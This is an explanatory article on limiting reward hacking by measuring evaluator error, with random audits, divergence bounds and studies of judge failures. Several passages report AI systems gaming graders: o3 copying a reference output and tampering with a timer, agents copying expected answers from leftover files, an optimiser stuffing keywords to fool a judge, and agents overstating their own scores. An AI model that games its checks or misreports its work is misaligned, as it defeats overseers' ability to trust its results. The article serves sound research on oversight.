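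The checks also have to be accurate. If a check misses half of the broken programs, 80% of the programs in the running example appear to work. The corrected reward then averages 0.8 instead of 0.6, and the loss before an alarm rises from about 290 to about 2,000. If the policy learns to write broken programs that pass the check, the alarm may never go off. Li and colleagues assume that their stronger test is reliable and that its errors don't depend on the policy, which is hard to guarantee when training pushes the policy to pass the test.

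The auditor must choose tasks at random with known probabilities, but those probabilities can differ between tasks. The policy discussed earlier fails on the ten most valuable of 10,000 tasks, and checking 1% of tasks at random has a 90% chance of missing all ten. The auditor can check valuable tasks more often, as long as each correction is divided by the probability of checking that task. The policy keeps all the excess reward from any task that has no chance of being checked.

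## Can these bounds be calculated for a real AI system?

Some of the numbers needed to calculate these bounds are easy to get. For example, the developer chooses what share of programs an auditor checks. But nobody knows how to measure the weight that a human reviewer gave to the true account of a model's behaviour before seeing any of its work.

| Input | How a developer can get it | Main difficulty |
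|---|---|---|
| Range of the evaluator's errors, $M$ | From the highest and lowest possible rewards and values | More may be at stake than the reward |
| Divergence from the trusted policy | By comparing the probabilities both models give to the new policy's output | Grows with the length of the output |
| Information about the errors | Upper limit from the number of verdicts | A policy may predict some errors without feedback |
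| Prior weight on the truth | By reading it off, if the evaluator is a program with an explicit list of hypotheses | People and language models have no such list |
| Rate and accuracy of checks | By choosing the rate and testing the accuracy against a better standard | Accuracy can fall on work that has learned to pass |

### Error ranges and error rates

If reward and true value both lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, so $M$ is at most 2. $M$ is 1 for a pass-or-fail evaluator that never rejects good work. The tails of the error matter only for reward models with no maximum score, such as the two that Kwa and colleagues examined.

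$M$ doesn't say how often the errors happen. Suppose a pass-or-fail evaluator accepts a share $\rho^+$ of bad work and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of good work. If a share $a$ of the policy's work is good, then

$$O = \rho^+(1-a) - \rho^- a.$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use in training. On a standard set of maths problems, one language-model checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. These errors nearly cancel for a policy that is right 60% of the time, which receives 0.04 too much reward per answer, but a policy that is right 20% of the time receives 0.24 too much.

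Rule-based maths checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of right ones, often because of formatting. Unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong code. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a persistent attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

These rates change with the policy. One checker in the survey, working without a reference answer, caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. If 60% of the answers were right in both cases, overestimates would add 0.13 per answer for the weak model and 0.33 for the strong one. A developer therefore has to measure the error rates again on the trained policy's work. But that requires knowing the true value of a sample of the work, which would also let the developer estimate the excess reward directly.

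### Divergence over long runs

A developer who has both models can estimate the KL divergence by generating answers with the new policy and averaging the log-ratio of the probabilities that the two models give them. Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the divergence of the whole answer is the sum over its $L$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \sum_{t=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

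where $y_{<t}$ is the text written so far. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token sounds negligible. Over 10,000 tokens it comes to 100 nats, and the square-root limit on the rise in overpayment is then $M\sqrt{50}$, or about $7M$. The rise can never exceed $M$ anyway, so the limit is empty.

| Tokens | Total at 0.01 nats per token | Limit on the rise in overpayment | Nats per token that would keep the limit at $0.1M$ |
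|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | $0.1M$ | 0.01 |
| 200 | 2 | $M$ | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 100 | $7M$ | 0.000002 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | $71M$ | 0.00000002 |

A sharper inequality wouldn't help. With 100 nats, a policy can make certain a behaviour that the trusted policy shows once in $10^{43}$ runs.

Current agents write a great deal. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with 4 to 18 hours for each. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, used an average of 211 million tokens per task, counting both input and output. Only the model's own output adds to the divergence, because the tools would respond the same way to either policy. But even if output were only 1% of the total, a divergence of 0.01 nats per output token would add up to about 21,000 nats.

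Much of this divergence may be harmless, such as a new preference for short sentences. The relevant divergence is how far the distribution of the evaluator's errors has moved, which is never larger than the divergence of the full outputs and can be far smaller. But to estimate it, a developer again has to know the true value of the work.

The KL bound is therefore useful mainly for short outputs, such as a label or a choice from a menu, and for best-of-n selection, where the limit on the KL divergence depends on the number of samples and not on their length. For example, picking the best of four outputs gives a KL divergence of at most 0.64 nats.

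### How much worse do evaluators get?

Because an evaluator's error rates change during training, the most useful measurements track them while a policy is trained on its judgments. The 2024 study by Wen and colleagues is an example, though now a historical one, since its models had about 7 billion parameters. They recruited 35 people to judge answers about long passages, allowing three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge programs, allowing ten minutes per program. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the trained or the untrained model. The researchers measured how often people approved wrong work using only questions that both models had got wrong, so the increase in mistaken approvals doesn't come from a change in how many answers were wrong.

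In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked a judge model's errors during training. Their policies answered medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer. The judge marked which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria marked as met. The researchers trained one set of policies with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit and had three frontier models check whether the answers met them. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models marked the criterion as unmet.

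The third case is the production prompt mentioned earlier, which won far more approvals from a judge without finding defects any more precisely. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems, mostly for contract review, in which one language model (the optimiser) rewrites the instructions of another (the agent) to get higher scores from a judge. In one system, the judge compared the agent's explanation of each defect with a human reviewer's and gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimiser rewrote the instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those keywords.

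| Evaluator | What the figure measures | Before, or early in training | After, or late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after training on a reward for this task | Wrong answers they approved | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| People, after training on a general reward | Wrong answers they approved | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Weak judge, medical | Newly credited criteria that were wrong | 39% | 65% |
| Weak judge, science | Newly credited criteria that were wrong | 63% | 75% |
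| Strong judge, medical | Newly credited criteria that were wrong | 15–21% | No upward trend |
| Strong judge, science | Newly credited criteria that were wrong | 19–28% | No upward trend |
| Production judge | Explanations it passed | 23.1% | 80.0% |

The rows measure different things, so the sizes aren't comparable. If the explanations in the last row got no better, the overpayment rose by 56.9 points. That is probably about right, given how the optimiser got the increase, but the evidence is weak because Wahi's test suites had between 9 and 100 cases and the pass rates come from single runs.

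The rubric study is the strongest of the three. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria. Late in training, it was wrong about nearly two-thirds of the criteria it newly credited. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

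Even with the strong judge, frontier models grading without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers and rated the trained model's lower on factual correctness and concision. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so the policy included more. The error is in the standard rather than in a belief about the facts, so a bound on excess reward measured against the rubric wouldn't detect it.

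Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They showed the policy the rubric, let it answer, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write those answers without the rubric. This is a KL divergence per token, and it shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric. In all four runs it tracked the frontier models' scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and it was smallest within 100 steps of their peak. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, but it can't go into the KL bound because it doesn't measure distance from a trusted policy.

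### A benchmark audit

Cole and colleagues checked all 2,912 attempts by 14 models for deliberate exploits, such as altering the grader or recovering hidden answers. Language models read every attempt, and people checked each finding included in the count. They found exploit attempts in 38 of the 2,912 (1.3%). Only eight of these earned any reward, and none raised a score by tampering with the grader. Because people checked only what the language models had flagged, the count is more reliable against false alarms than against missed exploits. Reviewers had also used agents to attack each task before accepting it, sometimes giving them the grader's source code, so there would probably be more successful exploits on less hardened tasks.

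Another result from the same benchmark is less reassuring than the audit. Agents could test their work on some of the cases, while the rest stayed hidden. On the tasks where both could be measured, the final work scored 18 points higher on the visible cases. If the hidden cases measure true value, an evaluator that rewarded the visible score would have given about 18 points too much reward. By comparison, counting the successful exploits at full reward would have raised no model's average by more than 0.13 points. Nearly all of the excess came from work that fitted the visible cases too closely, without anything the auditors would call cheating. Two tasks deliberately tested transfer to a different setting, which explains some of the gap, but it was still 12 points without them. When asked to predict their own hidden scores, the models overestimated by 21 points on average.

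### Which errors will a policy find?

An evaluator's error rate is a poor guide to how much damage its errors do. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the reward on 40% of the training questions. The model's final accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A policy can learn to trigger this error by writing "python", which it can't do with random errors.

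Mutual information accounts for this difference in principle, but the only easy estimate of it is the number of verdicts. That estimate is too high for the selection bound to be useful, even in a modest training run.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used a simpler measure of how often worthless answers earn a reward. They listed 14 kinds of worthless answer that judges sometimes accept, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they measured how often a small model produced each kind ($p$) and how often a judge accepted it ($f$). With 256 answers per training step, the *exposure* of each kind is $256\,p f$, the expected number of times per step that it earns a reward. Since these answers deserve no reward, $pf$ is also that kind's contribution to the initial gap between the average reward given and the average reward deserved.

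The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main training runs against seven judges. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. In a further test, the researchers put one pattern into 2% of the fine-tuning examples and another into 1%. The judge accepted the first 61% of the time and the second 90%. Both policies exploited the more common pattern first, as exposure predicted.

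The method can rank only loopholes that someone has listed. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it. The original model gave answers of these kinds only 19 times in 174,760, so the researchers had to teach it the patterns before it would exploit them.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created the errors themselves by adding 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The average excess over the original judge's score is therefore exactly half the share of answers with that feature. The range $M$ was 0.5 in all eight settings, but exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 in six and never began in the other two. Exploitation began by step 116 for features that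 occurred about as often in good answers as in bad ones. It took more than 450 steps for two features that occurred mostly in bad answers, probably because training for quality kept suppressing them.

### Models that reason about the grader

Some models can work out how someone will grade them, so they don't need to find the grader's mistakes by trial and error. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a post from 2025, collects early cases. Asked to write a faster program for a graphics chip, OpenAI's o3 had its program copy the reference solution's output, and called this a "cheating route" in a code comment. o3 later tampered with the timer. The evaluator METR found that o3 attempted reward hacking in 1% to 2% of its runs.

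Wahi reports a similar case in which agents found old result files in their workspace and copied the expected answers from them. One wrote in its reasoning, "We will output this exact string." The agents passed all 47 cases, while the same system without file access passed 68.1%.

It is less clear how common such reasoning is and how much it matters. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that models in the o3 line reasoned about tests and graders more often as reinforcement learning went on, while the later GPT-5.5 did so less often than the late o3 checkpoint. The researchers say they can rarely tell whether such reasoning caused what the model did. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that frontier models only very rarely wrote that they were under evaluation, though they may sometimes notice without writing it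 down. But in late 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, described an experiment with "impossible" tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, and more capable models generally cheated more.

The selection bound applies whether or not a model intends to cheat, but it doesn't limit what the model gains from facts it can predict before the first verdict. For example, a model might be able to guess from the task description that the tests cover only small inputs.

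### What does the evaluator believe?

Calculating the bound for learning evaluators requires the prior weight $w$ of the true hypothesis, which is known if the grader is a simple program with an explicit prior. Suppose the grader treats 101 possible success rates, from 0% to 100% in steps of one point, as equally likely. Then $w = 1/101$, and the budget for errors is 4.6 nats. If the true rate is on the list and stays constant, and the grader learns whether each program it grades succeeds, it gives at most 152 too much reward in total over 10,000 programs worth 1 each, or 1.5% per program. This calculation fits a finished model better than a policy in training, whose success rate will change.

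Even people's current beliefs are hard to measure. Wen and colleagues asked their evaluators how confident they were, but they paid the programming students \$9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, \$4 for a correct one at 75% and \$2 for answering 50%. A wrong verdict earned \$1 at full confidence and \$2 at 75%. A student with no idea whether a program worked would therefore expect \$5 from claiming certainty, \$3 from claiming 75% and \$2 from admitting ignorance. The researchers chose these payments to discourage 50% answers, and they warn readers not to treat the reported confidence levels as probabilities.

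Lang and Forré work out what one would have to know to correct an evaluator's feedback for mistaken beliefs:

- the features of the work that the evaluator cares about
- how strongly each feature is present in every possible piece of work
- how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, given what they saw
- any restrictions on how much the evaluator could value each feature

They also assume that the evaluator gives an exact score to everything they see. Each score then gives a linear equation in the unknown values, and one can try to solve the system.

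Suppose a reviewer values a program for working (worth $a$) and for having documentation (worth $b$), and believes that every documented program works. A score of 1 for a documented program then shows only that $a + b = 1$. If the program is actually broken, its true value is $b$ and the excess reward is $1 - b$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Scores for more documented programs would not narrow that range.

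One different observation would be enough to determine $a$ and $b$. If the reviewer sees a program without documentation, believes that it works and gives it a score of 0.9, then $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$. In general, the feedback determines the true value of a piece of work if its actual features are a linear combination of the features that the evaluator believed were present on other occasions. Here, the features of a broken but documented program, (0, 1), equal (1, 1) minus (1, 0). Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the ambiguity vanishes for all possible work. Knowing in advance that documentation has no value of its own would also have been enough.

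Nobody has a list of the features that a real reviewer cares about. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute model is enough if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. A richer model is more likely to include the reviewer's real features, but it is harder to make complete because each extra feature is another unknown for the feedback to determine. Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this.

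### How good are the checks?

A developer can avoid modelling beliefs by checking outcomes, if the checks are accurate. But a check's accuracy on ordinary work can also be misleading. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) compares a commercial system's judge with human verdicts using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.42 on randomly chosen questions but 0.04 on cases the judge had flagged as faulty. Part of the drop comes from selecting cases by the judge's own verdict, but a developer who acted on the flags would still have relied on the judge where its agreement with humans was close to chance.

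Tuning a judge on a small sample creates the same problem. Wahi's team adjusted a code-quality judge until it matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of 15 repositories, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54. The team also didn't have enough human labels, so a second model, tuned to human scores, supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54. The three-model panel in the rubric study is a more credible standard because it agreed with human graders about as well as they tend to agree with each other. But its verdicts still differ from a human grader's about as much as another human's would, and a policy could learn to exploit mistakes that the panel and the training judge share.

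### Are the bounds worth using?

One view is that a bound can be a step in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The bound lets a developer derive a limit on the loss from premises that can be tested. Suppose random checks find that a pass-or-fail evaluator wrongly accepted 40 of 2,000 outputs from a fixed model. With 95% confidence, the true share is below about 2.6%. If the developer now lets the evaluator pick the best of four outputs, no output becomes more than four times as likely, so wrongly accepted work makes up at most about 10.4% of what it picks. Wahi likewise treats the KL bound as a statement of what a limit on behaviour achieves, and treats whether a real evaluator's errors meet the bound's assumptions as a separate empirical question.

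Developers could also change the rules so that the policy has less reason or opportunity to exploit the evaluator. Some reward hacking happens because a task is impossible or its checker is broken, so cheating is the only way to earn reward. Developers could let an agent appeal against the task and state how likely the appeal is to succeed, then grade that forecast with a Brier score so that an honest estimate gets the best expected score. This would not penalise an agent that fails to appeal, so developers would also have to penalise missed appeals, for example by including some tasks they know to be impossible. Occasional expensive audits, and checkers that keep a record of earlier exploits, could make cheating even harder.

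Wahi's team built a system of this kind. One model proposes changes to an agent's instructions and another reviews them. Neither model can apply the changes, and fixed mechanical checks can overrule the reviewer's approval. Some test suites contain a case that no honest answer can pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. The checks blocked or reversed 13 changes over about fifty rounds. The study had no comparison group, and Wahi acknowledges that the reviewer, itself a language model, has the same weaknesses as any other judge.

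The main objection is that there are too many possible exploits for anyone to characterise, and that more capable models will find ones nobody has imagined. This is a strong objection to any method that starts from a list, whether of loopholes (exposure scores), hypotheses (Bayesian evaluators) or features (belief models). It is much weaker against limits that hold for every possible error. A cap on what is at stake, a limit on the number of samples and a random check don't depend on which exploit the policy finds, though the check must be able to detect that the result is bad.

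That suggests which bounds developers can use now:

- **Frequent tasks with outcomes that someone can verify**, such as short programs and maths problems with known answers. Random checks work here, at the costs worked out earlier, and give an unbiased estimate of overpayment as well as an alarm.
- **Choosing among outputs of a fixed model.** The best-of-n limits need only the number of samples and, for the tighter ones, an audit of the model's ordinary output.
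- **Choosing among finished versions of a model.** Here the selection bound on hidden tasks is small, because the choice reveals only a few bits.
- **Short outputs from a slightly changed model**, where the total divergence is well below 2 nats.

Most of these bounds do not cover reinforcement learning on long tasks, because the policy diverges too far and receives too much feedback. Random checks still work if there are enough tasks and someone has the resources to verify the results. For a single long project whose result nobody can verify, the only usable limit is on the amount at stake. Developers can reduce that amount by restricting what the system may do before someone has examined its work.
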